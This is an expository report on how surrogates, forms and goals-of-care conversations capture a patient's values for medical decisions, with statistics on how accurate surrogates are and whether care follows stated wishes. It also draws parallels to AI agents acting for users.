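# Eliciting a person's values well enough to delegate decisions to an AI

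## What does it mean to decide for someone, and how is success measured?

Surrogate decision-making is making a choice for someone who cannot make it at the time. Medicine depends on it because patients who are unconscious or confused still need treatment, and researchers have spent decades testing how well relatives, doctors and documents stand in for them. People have since begun to delegate decisions to AI agents, which are systems that act for a person as well as give advice. Like a relative, an agent must infer what one particular person would choose in a case that nobody discussed.

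Suppose a woman in her seventies has told her family, "I don't want to be kept alive on machines." She now has pneumonia and is too ill to speak. Her doctors propose a ventilator, which would breathe for her while antibiotics treat the infection. They expect her to need it for several days and think she will probably recover. Her son has to decide for her. Taken literally, her statement rules out the ventilator. But she may have been picturing a permanent coma, in which case he can infer very little from it about whether she would accept a ventilator for several days.

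Doctors meet this problem in practice. Heyland (2020), in *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)*, recalls visiting a fit older woman who told him, "I would never want to be on machines." Heyland, a critical care doctor, asked whether she would accept them temporarily if she had a chance of getting back to her usual health. She became unsure and replied, "I don't know—what do you think?" She later explained that she had meant she didn't want machines to prolong her dying. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* gives a similar example of an older person with stable heart failure who might want a breathing tube for a few days of acute pneumonia, even though some such patients initially ask not to be resuscitated. Both examples are clinicians' illustrations, and Heyland uses his to argue for a different kind of planning. They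 show that a person's stated wishes can differ from what they would want in a specific situation, but not how often this happens.

A traveller might tell an AI agent, "I care about price but not at any cost," and leave it to book a trip. The agent finds a flight that is 90 euros cheaper but leaves at five in the morning. The instruction doesn't specify how much a night's sleep is worth to this traveller. Companies already sell agents for this job. *Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent* (Dent, 2026) describes one that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, though *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for its customers. The stakes are far lower than at the bedside, and the traveller, unlike the patient, can still answer a question. But both delegates have to get from a general statement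 to a specific choice.

### The standards for deciding for a patient

A surrogate is the person, usually a relative, who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. Patients may choose one in advance. If they haven't, most US states direct clinicians to the next of kin in a fixed order, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007).

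The legal standard determines what a surrogate should aim at. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to work out what the patient would want in the present circumstances if she could decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* grounds this standard in respect for autonomy: doctors defer to a competent patient's own decision, so they should try to follow that decision after she loses the capacity to make it. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate asks what would be good for the patient. Courts and clinicians have usually answered in generic terms, asking what a reasonable person would want and considering goods such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of lost abilities.

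The orthodox legal view ranks these standards. A surrogate follows the patient's written instructions if there are any, then uses substituted judgment based on her known values and past decisions, and turns to best interests only when too little is known about her or she has never been able to make such decisions. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, a substituted judgment should rest on the patient's recorded preferences, her views about how life should be lived, how she constructed her life story, and her attitudes to sickness, suffering and certain procedures. Most of these are general, and only the recorded preferences, and perhaps her attitude to a particular procedure, come close to answering the son's question.

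An American surrogate's goal is to predict the patient's choice, but in England and Wales every decision for a person who lacks capacity must be in that person's best interests. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) state that this is not a test of substituted judgment. The decision-maker must still consider the person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, and a well-considered written statement is likely to carry particular weight. No factor has automatic priority, however, so the person's likely choice is one consideration among several.

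An advance directive is a document in which a person states treatment wishes, names a surrogate, or both, in case they later can't make decisions themselves. The part that states wishes is often called a living will. The National Cancer Institute's *Advance Directives* lists "the use of machines to keep you alive", such as ventilators and dialysis machines, as one of the most common subjects of a living will, so the woman's sentence is close to standard wording. The Mayo Clinic advises people to think about "if, when and for how long" they would want a ventilator, but her sentence doesn't specify when or for how long.

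Putting the sentence in a legal document does not remove the difficulty. Baumann, Kruse and colleagues (2023), in *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units*, review a German study of 477 patients who died in intensive care, of whom 13% had a directive. The treating clinicians judged only half of those directives applicable, because in the other half they did not think that the patient's state matched the conditions written down. When researchers went back through the records, they found a match for 89%. Trained readers with the same documents thus disagreed about whether the moment the patient had written about had arrived. (The researchers, of course, already knew that every one of these patients had died.)

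Such documents mostly concern life-sustaining treatment. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is an attempt to restart a stopped heart. Mechanical ventilation takes over breathing and usually requires intubation, the placing of a tube in the windpipe. Tube feeding delivers nutrients and fluids through a vein or into the stomach, and dialysis removes waste from the blood when the kidneys fail. Antibiotics are also included, since a person near the end of life may prefer to leave an infection untreated. A person who refuses any of these still receives comfort care, also called palliative care, which treats pain and other symptoms.

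Doctors also speak of goals of care, the overall aim of treatment as distinct from particular treatments. Klement and Marks (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Utilizing "Goals of Care" as a Clinical Buzz Phrase*, propose settling first whether the main aim is to cure, to prolong life or to maximise comfort, and only then asking about the patient's own aims, such as staying mobile, keeping a clear mind or attending a family event. They wrote the paper because clinicians use the phrase to mean different things. In their example, a hospital doctor asked a palliative care team to discuss "goals of care" with a man who had advanced cancer, by which the doctor meant resuscitation and intensive care. The team recommended a hospice at home, which displeased the doctor, who thought the man might still have cancer treatment. A goal of care would help the son of the woman with pneumonia more than a list of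 machines would. If her aim is to get home and live as before, a few days on a ventilator may help her do that.

### What an AI agent has to go on

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent connects a language model to outside tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent takes in the state of the task, selects an action, receives the result and continues until the task is done. A model trained on general data has no information about the particular user. Personalising it means supplying some, so that the same request can lead to different actions for different people.

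There are several ways to give a model information about a person. The simplest is to put a written description of the person in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the request. Another is to store the person's past choices and insert the relevant ones as examples. A third is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the person's data. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, find a drawback in each. A short profile is efficient but loses detail. Stored records keep the detail, but the system may retrieve irrelevant ones. Fine-tuning adapts the model more deeply, but it takes more computing and needs a lot of data about one person, which rarely exists. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that fine-tuning risks overfitting, where a model treats accidents of a few past choices as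 lasting preferences.

Xu and colleagues also separate explicit preferences, which a user states, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour. Explicit statements are informative but sparse, so developers rely on inference. The son at the bedside similarly has one sentence his mother said and decades of watching what she chose.

### The hypothetical-scenario test

To measure how well a delegate decides for someone, researchers need something to compare the delegate's choice with. They cannot find out what an incapacitated patient wants at the time, which would be the obvious comparison. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains why. She may have left no record of her views on the matter, and nobody can ask her now. If she dies, they never can, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her,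 so that she answers differently than she would have before.

Researchers therefore study people who can still make their own decisions. Each person reads hypothetical scenarios and chooses a treatment in each. The predictor, who may be a spouse, a doctor or a computer model, separately guesses those choices, and the researchers count the matches. One scenario that Shalowitz and colleagues reproduce asks the person to imagine a major stroke, a coma lasting months, dependence on a breathing machine and a doctor who thinks recovery unlikely, and then to say whether staff should try to restart their heart if it stops. The review behind their paper pooled 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patient and surrogate and 19,526 paired answers. When the predictor is a model that has learned from some of a person's answers, researchers have to test it on held-out cases, which the person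 has answered but the model has not seen. Otherwise a good score might reflect only memory.

The method is good for comparing how closely a daughter, a doctor and a model each come when they answer the same questions about the same patient, and for testing whether giving one of them more information helps. Earp and colleagues defend it on those grounds, as the best approximation available. Where possible, they would add studies of people who are about to lose capacity, checking predictions against what those people say shortly before losing it and, if they recover, afterwards.

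These scores are a weaker guide to how often real decisions go right. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that they overstate surrogates' accuracy, because a relative in a real crisis has to absorb complicated medical facts while frightened or grieving. The scores also depend on which scenarios the researchers pick. More than 90% of the 151 scenarios involved a treatment needed to save or sustain life, so the scores are little evidence of how well a surrogate understands smaller decisions, and they don't cover everyday choices such as which flight to book.

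Another weakness of the test is that it treats any answer the person gives as correct, even one they have barely thought about. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, gave their participants no "undecided" option and concede that this pushed some into choices they did not fully understand. If Heyland had asked the woman he visited about ventilators without explaining them, she would presumably have said no. A son who predicted "no" would have been scored as correct, and might later have refused a treatment that she would have accepted once someone had explained it.

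### Scoring a predictor

The usual score is predictive accuracy, the share of a person's choices that the predictor gets right. It means little without the base rate, how common a choice is in the group. In one national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 American adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Someone who knew nothing about them individually could answer "no" for all of them and be right 75% of the time. Relatives averaged about 68% across the 16 pooled studies, and how good that is depends on how lopsided the answers to those scenarios were.

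Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sets of answers would match if they were independent, given how often each side gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

If 80 of 100 patients would refuse resuscitation and 20 would want it, a predictor that always outputs "refuse" is 80% accurate. To calculate chance agreement, we multiply the predictor's and the patients' rates for each answer and add the results. The predictor outputs "refuse" 100% of the time and "accept" 0% of the time, while the patients' rates are 80% and 20%, so chance agreement is (1 × 0.8) + (0 × 0.2) = 0.8. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0, because the predictor doesn't distinguish between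 patients.

A group of relatives, one for each patient, might predict refusal for 70 of the patients, correctly in 65 cases, and acceptance for the other 30, correctly in 15. They also score 80%, but they identify 15 of the 20 patients who want resuscitation, while the fixed rule identifies none. Chance agreement for the relatives is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so kappa is 0.18 / 0.38, or about 0.47.

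The fixed rule and the relatives also make different kinds of mistakes. All 20 of the fixed rule's errors would withhold a treatment that the patient wanted. Of the relatives' 20 errors, 5 would do that and 15 would impose a treatment that the patient would have refused. The relatives' predictive value, which is the share of their predictions of one kind that are right, is 65 out of 70 (93%) for "refuse" and 15 out of 30 (50%) for "accept". A doctor knows the prediction but not what the patient wants, so she can use predictive value to judge how far to trust the prediction.

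Real data can be even more lopsided. Bryant and colleagues interviewed 200 pairs of emergency-department patients and companions about imagined strokes. The companions were 96% accurate in predicting whether the patient would want a standard clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, yet kappa was only 0.18. They predicted the drug for 195 patients, 191 of them correctly, and no treatment for five, only one of them correctly. Predicting the drug for everyone would have been 97.5% accurate, slightly better than the companions.

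Bryant and colleagues regard the low kappa as misleading because of the kappa paradox. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, chance agreement is so high that a few mismatches lower kappa sharply. They also report an alternative statistic, Gwet's AC1, which is 0.96 on the same answers. They are right about the arithmetic, but the high AC1 mostly reflects how popular the drug was. Only five patients refused it, which is too few to show whether companions can spot a refusal. Their companions recognised one of the five.

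In another of their scenarios, patients chose between the standard drug and a place in a trial that would assign more patients to whichever treatment was doing better. The patients split 116 to 84 in favour of the trial, so companions could no longer score highly just by guessing the popular answer. They matched the patients' choices 49% of the time, no better than chance (kappa −0.02), but rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average.

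## How do clinicians find out what a person values, and does care follow?

When a companion guesses what a patient wants no better than chance, the obvious remedy is to ask the patient beforehand. Clinicians and lawyers have been designing forms and conversations for this since the late 1980s. These differ mostly in how specific the questions are, which range from whether to be resuscitated in a coma to what makes the person laugh.

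### Forms for recording wishes and values

Linda and Ezekiel Emanuel published the most specific of these forms, the Medical Directive, in 1989. It is a grid of treatments and illness scenarios, and the person gives a separate answer for each combination. People's answers depend heavily on the scenario. *Percent of Adults Refusing Selected Treatments in Hypothetical Health Scenarios* charts a survey of outpatients and members of the public that the Emanuels and colleagues published in 1991. Of those surveyed, 55% would refuse resuscitation if they were in a coma with a chance of recovery, and 83% would refuse it if they were in a persistent vegetative state, where a person has periods of wakefulness but no awareness. For mechanical ventilation the figures were 55% and 80%, so at least a quarter of these people would refuse a ventilator in one state but not in the other.

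The woman with pneumonia named a treatment but no scenario. The grid would have required one, though probably not the one she faced, since a few days of treatable pneumonia is neither a coma nor a vegetative state. A form written for a single disease can use scenarios the patient is likely to face. In a pilot trial, *“SpezPat”- common advance directives versus disease-centred advance directives* (2022), doctors' choices more often matched the wishes of patients with lung cancer when the doctors had read a disease-specific form than when they had read a common directive. The trial was small, though, and in three of its scenarios the type of form made little or no difference.

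A grid of answers also leaves out the reasons for them. *The Values History* (Doukas and McCullough, 1991) presents a form that records both. In the first part, the person chooses between length of life and quality of life, then marks which statements matter to them on a list covering subjects such as dignity, comfort and personal philosophy. They can also add their own. In the second part, they accept or refuse particular treatments, such as resuscitation, tube feeding and dialysis. They initial and date each decision and explain it in terms of the values they marked earlier. If someone has put length of life first and then refuses dialysis, the doctor can ask why while the person is still able to answer.

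For most treatments, the person's third option is to try the treatment and stop if it fails. They can limit the trial to a fixed period or let it run for as long as the doctor sees a benefit. Doukas and McCullough included this option because doctors often can't tell beforehand whether a ventilator or antibiotics will help a particular patient. They fault the Medical Directive for offering only trials that end on medical judgement, since a patient who sets an end date keeps more control. If the woman with pneumonia had chosen a one-week trial of the respirator, her son would have had an almost complete answer. The form's drawback is the time it takes to complete. Doukas and McCullough allow five visits or a year, and they expect some doctors to be reluctant.

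Lambert, Gibson and Nathanson, in a paper also called *The Values History* (1990), use the name for a different type of form, which came out of the National Values History Project at the University of New Mexico (1988–90). Gibson, in *Reflecting on Values* (1990), traces the form to a programme that trained volunteers to make medical decisions for hospital patients who had no family, many of them homeless or from nursing homes. These patients were very unlikely to have left instructions about ventilators, so the volunteers listed questions about what concerned them, most of which had nothing to do with medicine.

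The finished form has space for treatment wishes the person has already expressed, but most of it is open questions, such as "What makes you laugh/cry?", "What do you fear most?" and "How important is independence and self-sufficiency in your life?" Others cover doctors, religion, money and home, and people can finish by writing their own eulogy if they want to. Gibson argues that ordinary directives collect medical conclusions about imagined futures, whereas this form collects the premises, which are real now.

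That is a fair point about directives, but somebody still has to get from the premises to a conclusion. A son who reads that independence matters enormously to his mother has a reason to refuse the ventilator, because she would hate to depend on it. He also has a reason to accept it, because it may give her independence back. (Whether general values predict specific choices is a question that researchers have tested directly, and it has a section of its own below.)

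Patients see advantages in both approaches. In a randomised comparison published in 2002, researchers at two Pittsburgh clinics gave outpatients aged 55 or over either the Medical Directive or a values history designed by Pearlman. They later interviewed 25 people from each group by telephone. In the Medical Directive group, 84% thought the document would give them control over their end-of-life care, compared with 48% of the values history group. But 20% of the Medical Directive group worried that it would be hard to change their answers later, compared with 4% of the values history group. Everyone who completed the values history named a surrogate, compared with 79% of those who completed the Medical Directive.

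More than half of each group discussed the form with someone, but only one patient in each group raised it with a doctor. The researchers approached 275 people and enrolled 63. Of the rest, 143 refused to take part, so even this modest result comes from people who were unusually willing to fill in such forms. The result also concerns how people felt, and the researchers did not test which form leads to better decisions.

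### A goals-of-care conversation, step by step

People who fill in a form have to interpret the questions by themselves. In a conversation the clinician can follow up an answer, as Heyland did when he asked the woman who never wanted machines whether she would accept them for a while. Several groups have written scripts to help clinicians do this. The best known is the *Serious Illness Conversation Guide* (2023) from Ariadne Labs, an American centre for health systems research.

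*'It's given us the opportunity'* (2026) describes how two British hospital sites use the guide. Clinicians ask themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died in the next 12 months. If they wouldn't be, they offer a conversation at the next outpatient appointment, in a 30-minute double slot. The patient can decline the conversation or bring a relative to it. Suppose the woman in her seventies had heart failure and went to such an appointment a year before her pneumonia.

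The doctor first asks the patient's permission, then asks what she understands about her health and how much she wants to know about what may lie ahead. The doctor needs to know what she understands before asking anything else, because if she mistakenly believes that her heart is recovering, she will answer every later question with that recovery in mind.

Next, the doctor shares the prognosis, for which Ariadne Labs provides three alternative wordings. The doctor can tell her that the future is uncertain and that she could get sick quickly, give a range such as "weeks to months" if time is short, or warn her that everyday things may get harder. The doctor then stops talking and lets her react. *REMAP* (2017), a framework for training cancer doctors, similarly emphasizes the patient's reaction. The name stands for reframe, expect emotion, map out patient goals, align with goals and propose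 a plan. The doctor gives a short "headline" that things have changed and attends to the patient's emotions before asking about goals.

The doctor waits until then to ask what her most important goals would be if her health got worse, what worries her most, what gives her strength and which activities bring her joy. She might answer that she wants to stay in her own house and dreads a nursing home. The doctor also asks how much she would go through for a chance of living longer, which is the question closest to a treatment decision. She might say that she would put up with a few weeks in hospital if she could go home afterwards, but not if she would be bedridden. Unlike "no machines", that answer would let her son work out what to do about the ventilator.

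Ariadne Labs' 2017 version also had doctors ask which abilities were so critical that the patient couldn't imagine living without them. The 2023 version replaced that question with the one about joyful activities. Ariadne Labs wanted a more conversational tone and tested the new wording with patients, and the new question is kinder. But it is probably less useful to someone who later has to decide for the patient, because a person can enjoy gardening very much and still want to go on living if they can no longer do it.

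Before finishing, the doctor asks how much the people closest to the patient know about her wishes. The doctor then sums up what she seems to care about, recommends a plan and asks, "How does this plan seem to you?" This step is the best check in the conversation on the doctor's understanding, because she hears what the doctor has concluded from her values and can say if it is wrong. But her approval covers only the plan they discussed. If she has pneumonia a year later and can't speak, someone will have to draw a new conclusion from the notes.

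### Making people weigh one value against another

It is hard to tell patients apart by asking what they value, because most value the same things. In *Patient values informing medical treatment* (2017), two groups of adults, one from the general community and one referred to a planning clinic, both put dignity, avoiding pain and suffering, and staying independent at the top of the list and longevity at the bottom. People differ more in what they will give up when they can't have everything, which is what the doctor is trying to find out by asking about going through more for extra time.

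Values clarification methods are exercises that help people work out what they value, often by putting numbers on it. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (Van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026) covers the methods that produce quantitative preferences. The review was done for a special interest group of ISPOR, an international society for health economics and outcomes research. The methods start from attributes, the features on which treatments differ, such as pain, time at home and length of life. In point allocation, the person divides a fixed total, usually 100 points, among the attributes according to how important each one is to them.

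Such weights are hard to interpret unless we know how much the options differ on each attribute. The traveller offered the five o'clock flight might say that price matters more to him than sleep, but he would presumably not get up at three in the morning to save five euros. To address this, swing weighting has people judge how much the change from the worst to the best level of each attribute matters to them. They give the most important change a score of 100 and score the others relative to it.

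In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare attributes two at a time. Suppose a patient judges comfort to be twice as important as being at home, and being at home twice as important as living longer. To be consistent, she should find comfort four times as important as living longer. Weights in those proportions that add up to 1 are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. (If her third comparison comes out differently, her answers conflict and the calculated weights are a compromise.) A program can then score each treatment from 0 to 1 on each attribute and add up the results:

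score = (4/7 × comfort) + (2/7 × time at home) + (1/7 × length of life)

If intensive care rates 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 on the three attributes, its score is about 0.36. Comfort care at home, with ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, scores 0.80, so it suits her better.

The sum assumes that each attribute counts for the same amount whatever the others are, which is often false near the end of life. Someone might greatly value another year at home with their family but place no value on another year in a permanent coma, and no single weight for length of life can represent both preferences. Designers can try to choose attributes that don't interact in this way, but van Til and colleagues found only four studies that gave such interactions as a reason for removing an attribute.

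Other methods infer a person's values from their choices. In a discrete choice experiment, the person repeatedly picks one of two or more hypothetical treatments, and a statistical model estimates the weights that best explain the picks. Adaptive conjoint analysis starts with ratings and rankings and uses the answers to decide which choices to present next. In the threshold technique, one attribute of an option gets better or worse until the person switches. If the traveller turns down the early flight when it saves him 90 euros but takes it when it saves him 150, then avoiding the early start is worth between 90 and 150 euros to him.

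Van Til and colleagues found 50 studies of such exercises, but there is little evidence that the exercises improve decisions. Twenty-eight of the studies were purely descriptive, and fewer than half measured any effect on decisions. Adaptive conjoint analysis was the most common method, used in 16 studies. Most people found the exercises helpful and not too long, though some were confused by the instructions or overloaded with information.

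Researchers most often measured decisional conflict, meaning how uncomfortable people feel about a decision. According to the review, the exercise reduced it more than educational material or simply thinking about one's values did in three controlled studies out of seven. That count may be too high, since the review's results section lists one of the three, on knee replacement, as finding no difference.

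A person can be comfortable with a choice that doesn't fit their values, so a reduction in decisional conflict would not show that the choice fits. Eleven studies examined whether people chose the treatment that best matched their elicited weights, but only two measured intended choices both before and after the exercise. Both reported closer agreement for at least one version of the exercise. Van Til and colleagues conclude that no method has proved best. Most of the studies concern decisions patients make for themselves soon afterwards, such as whether to have a screening test or a knee operation. Only two, both descriptive, deal with advanced cancer in general, so the review offers little guidance on whether weights elicited today would help a relative decide about life-sustaining treatment next year.

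### Does treatment follow what people have said?

Even a perfect record of someone's values is of little use if it doesn't affect their treatment. The best-known early test of whether it does was the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatment (SUPPORT), an American trial published in 1995. Specially trained nurses talked with seriously ill hospital patients and their families about what they wanted and told the doctors, who also received estimates of how the patients were likely to fare.

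The investigators expected an improvement and found none. Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders more often or earlier, and patients spent just as many days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died (Shapiro, 2023). Patients reported just as much pain, and hospitals used as many resources. The investigators concluded that the result "casts a pall" over the hope that extra skilled staff time would be enough.

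Doctors in the SUPPORT trial became no better at knowing which of their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation. The information apparently never got through to them, so the trial doesn't show what they would have done with it.

Later programmes have concentrated on getting doctors and patients to talk. The Serious Illness Care Program combines the conversation guide with training and changes to hospital routines. *The Serious Illness Care Program in Oncology* (Karim, Levine and Simon, 2022) summarises the programme's results in cancer care, including a trial that randomised groups of clinicians. Conversations became more frequent, happened earlier and were of better quality, and patients had less anxiety and depression. Whether treatment matched patients' goals was one of the trial's two main outcomes, but the trial did not find an improvement.

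A lighter intervention called Jumpstart gives patients and their hospital doctors a prompt tailored to the patient. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention*, tested it with 150 people at two hospitals. Doctors documented a discussion for 21% of patients with Jumpstart, compared with 8% under usual care, but most patients still had no documented discussion.

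Training doesn't always achieve even that much. *Effect of a multi-component palliative care intervention on goals of care discussions* (2025) reports on one emergency department whose staff received communication workshops, decision support and feedback on their performance. The study covered the records of 153 very ill patients. Of those seen before the programme, 38.2% had a goals-of-care conversation, compared with 40.3% of those seen after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The later period ran into the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, which probably hindered the programme. Of the 60 conversations, 46 were followed by a change such as a new resuscitation order, a different care plan or a move to a hospice. But the study had no comparison group for those changes, and staff may have talked mainly to patients whose plans were about to change anyway.

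Follow-up studies also find that values and treatment are only loosely connected. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation Among Patients Treated With Maintenance Dialysis* (2023) asked people on long-term dialysis what kind of care they would value if they became seriously ill. The most common answer was care focused on comfort. Yet most of those who died during the study had fairly intensive treatment, whatever they had answered. Most had never documented their wishes. Most also said they would want life-prolonging treatment if they had to decide at the time of the survey, so some of the intensive care may have been what they had last asked for.

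Planning may also help some patients more than others. Prigerson, Viola and colleagues (2023), in *Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care*, followed 278 people with advanced cancer until they died. They compared completing a do-not-resuscitate order, naming a surrogate and discussing the end of life with a doctor. The association between these activities and care that fitted patients' values varied with the patients' priorities. One plausible reason is that a do-not-resuscitate order helps only those who want less treatment.

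### How a stated goal gets lost in a hospital

*Assessment of Discordance Between Surrogate Care Goals and Medical Treatment* (Comer, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) looked at a later stage, when the patient can no longer decide and a surrogate has chosen a goal. The study recruited 363 incapacitated patients aged 65 or over, and their surrogates, at three hospitals in the American Midwest. Each surrogate chose one of three goals, which were comfort without measures to prolong life, an intermediate goal of some hospital care with the option of refusing anything too burdensome, or extending life even if that meant more pain. Researchers then searched the medical records for treatments or orders that conflicted with the chosen goal.

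For 169 patients, or 46.6%, at least one treatment or order conflicted with the goal of their care. The most common conflict was an order for full resuscitation, found for 41 patients with a comfort goal and 93 with an intermediate goal. The hospitals assumed that every patient wanted resuscitation unless someone had ordered otherwise, so the default stayed in force when nobody raised the subject or changed the order. The order had no consequences for most of these patients, but ten people whose surrogates had not chosen the goal of extending life as much as possible received CPR. Only 11 patients had that goal and a treatment or order that conflicted with it.

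The 46.6% figure depends on some debatable classifications. Comer and colleagues count a full resuscitation order as a conflict when the surrogate picked the intermediate goal, though such a surrogate might well want the patient's heart restarted. They also report a narrower measure that, for patients with a comfort goal, counts only intensive care, intubation or ventilation, surgery and CPR. By that measure, 62 patients (17.1%) had treatment at odds with the goal. This is the better estimate of how often patients received substantial treatment against the surrogate's wishes. Neither figure measures how often treatment conflicted with what the patient would have wanted, since the surrogates may have been wrong about that.

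Conflicts were less common when the surrogate saw the patient often or thought that staff communicated well, although the second association disappeared under the narrower measure. A more direct remedy is to turn a goal into an instruction that staff have to carry out. The Institute of Medicine's *Dying in America* (2015) describes one such system, Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST), which began in Oregon in the early 1990s. A clinician discusses treatment with a seriously ill person and signs orders that apply at home, in a nursing home and in hospital. Ambulance crews must follow these orders, whereas a living will may not be at hand when they arrive.

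*Prevalence and predictors of advance directive among terminally ill patients in Taiwan* (2022) found that staff complied with 99% of written directives. But caregivers, mostly the patients' children, had signed 95% of them, on average about eight days before the patient died, mainly because the prognosis was poor and death was imminent. Staff can easily follow a directive that the family signs this late, because it addresses the patient's actual condition, but the decision in it is usually the family's.

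### Deciding in advance, or preparing to decide

Results like these led some doctors to ask whether patients should make treatment decisions in advance at all. Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning*, argue that the traditional aim of having them do so is "fundamentally flawed". People are poor at predicting what they would want in a state they have never been in, and often accept disabilities they once thought unbearable. (Later sections cover the evidence on how stable preferences are.) Even a firm preference may not fit the situation that arises. In their example, which is close to that of the woman with pneumonia, a patient with lung cancer refuses mechanical ventilation and then has acute heart failure, which a short time on a ventilator could treat.

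They add that directives tend to cover the wrong decisions. A daughter whose father has dementia may never have to decide about a ventilator, but she may have to decide repeatedly whether to send him back to hospital for antibiotics when he gets pneumonia from inhaling food. General statements of values, such as "dignity" or "freedom from pain", are too broad to settle whether he should go.

Sudore and Fried propose that planning should prepare patients and surrogates to make the best decision with their clinicians when the time comes. The patient first chooses a surrogate and checks that this person is willing. The patient then works out what matters to them, starting from illnesses they have had or seen in others. The doctor asks what they would hope for and worry about in that situation, and whether any condition would be worse than death. After each major change in health, the doctor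 asks again, for example whether another hospital stay like the last one would be worth it.

The third step is to agree how much leeway the surrogate has. The doctor might ask what should happen if the patient wants to die at home and the family can't manage the care, and whether there are decisions the surrogate must never change. This step helps the surrogate as well as the patient, since relatives report guilt when they can't keep a promise about dying at home. It also establishes which of the patient's statements are instructions and which are only guidance. None of the forms described above is mainly designed to collect that information. The woman with pneumonia could have helped her son by telling him whether to treat "no machines" as a strict rule or use his judgement.

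Defenders of directives reply that the failures come from how people have used them, a case *Hope for the Future* (2005) had already made. Once a patient has completed the form, clinicians typically treat planning as finished and rarely reopen the conversation as the patient's health declines. After that, hospitals are likely to ask only whether the patient has a directive, a question American law requires them to ask. On this view, an old form that nobody has discussed is a poor test of what directives could do. Defenders can also point to better results from fuller programmes. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* (2017) cites trials in which advance care planning made clinicians and families more likely to understand and follow a patient's wishes.

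SUPPORT counts against this defence, because it provided much of the extra attention that defenders ask for and had no effect. But it tested a hospital intervention for people who were already very ill, and the planning defenders have in mind begins earlier and continues for years. The Institute of Medicine takes a middle position, calling living wills "disappointingly ineffective" but being more hopeful about planning as a repeated discussion that becomes more specific as a person's health changes.

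In practice the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Sudore and Fried would keep directives, but treat them as one piece of information among several. They accept that a severely ill patient with stable preferences may want to write those preferences down, and that surrogates find decisions harder when they have no idea what the patient wanted. Both sides want patients to choose a surrogate, talk to that person and revisit the subject. They disagree about what to do when a written instruction seems to apply but the surrogate or doctor thinks circumstances have changed. Following the instruction strictly protects the patient from relatives who would rather follow their own wishes, but it can also hold the patient to a sentence written without this illness in mind.

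The case against deciding in advance is also stronger than the evidence for the alternative. When Sudore and Fried proposed their three steps, they left for future research whether the steps lead to better decisions, or to treatment that reflects an informed choice.

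## Do general statements of values predict specific choices?

However a patient records her values, someone will have to use them to decide on a particular treatment. If general statements predict specific choices well, one short statement can cover decisions nobody foresaw. Otherwise, a surrogate who has read the statement must still work out most of what the patient would choose.

Researchers have tested this by asking the same people about their general values and their specific choices. In *Discordance between patients' stated values and treatment preferences for end-of-life care*, Heyland, Heyland and colleagues (2017) define values as a person's overarching philosophy or most important priorities, such as spending time with family, and distinguish them from preferences, which concern particular treatments or states of health. Some tests ask people for a general instruction or goal,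 while others have them rate a list of separate values.

### General instructions and goals

In an early test published in 1992, Schneiderman and colleagues asked 104 seriously ill patients for general instructions about their treatment and for their wishes about specific procedures. The general instructions were stable over a year but predicted the specific wishes poorly. People who had answered the general question carelessly would probably have answered it differently a year later, so these patients seem to have had a settled general view that didn't determine which procedures they wanted.

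Winter, Parks and Diamond (2010), in *Ask a different question, get a different answer*, tested how well answers to a standard living-will question predict preferences for specific treatments. They telephoned 202 people aged 70 or over in the Philadelphia area, asked them the living-will question, and asked how strongly they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in six states of poor health. Answers to the living-will question explained at most 23% of the variation in treatment preferences, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.48. The link was strongest for the worst state, a severe stroke with coma, which is presumably close to what people imagine when they answer a living-will question.

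Fischer and colleagues (1997) tested whether asking people for an overall goal of care could replace asking them about specific treatments. They surveyed 716 physicians, who answered as if they were the patients. In six illness scenarios, the physicians chose a goal and accepted or refused 11 interventions. For a goal to count as predictive enough, at least 80% of the physicians who chose it had to make the treatment choice it predicted.

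A surrogate who relied on the goal "treat everything" or "comfort" would almost always have had at most a one-in-five chance of getting a particular intervention wrong. The chance would often have been higher with "attempt cure" or "quality of life".

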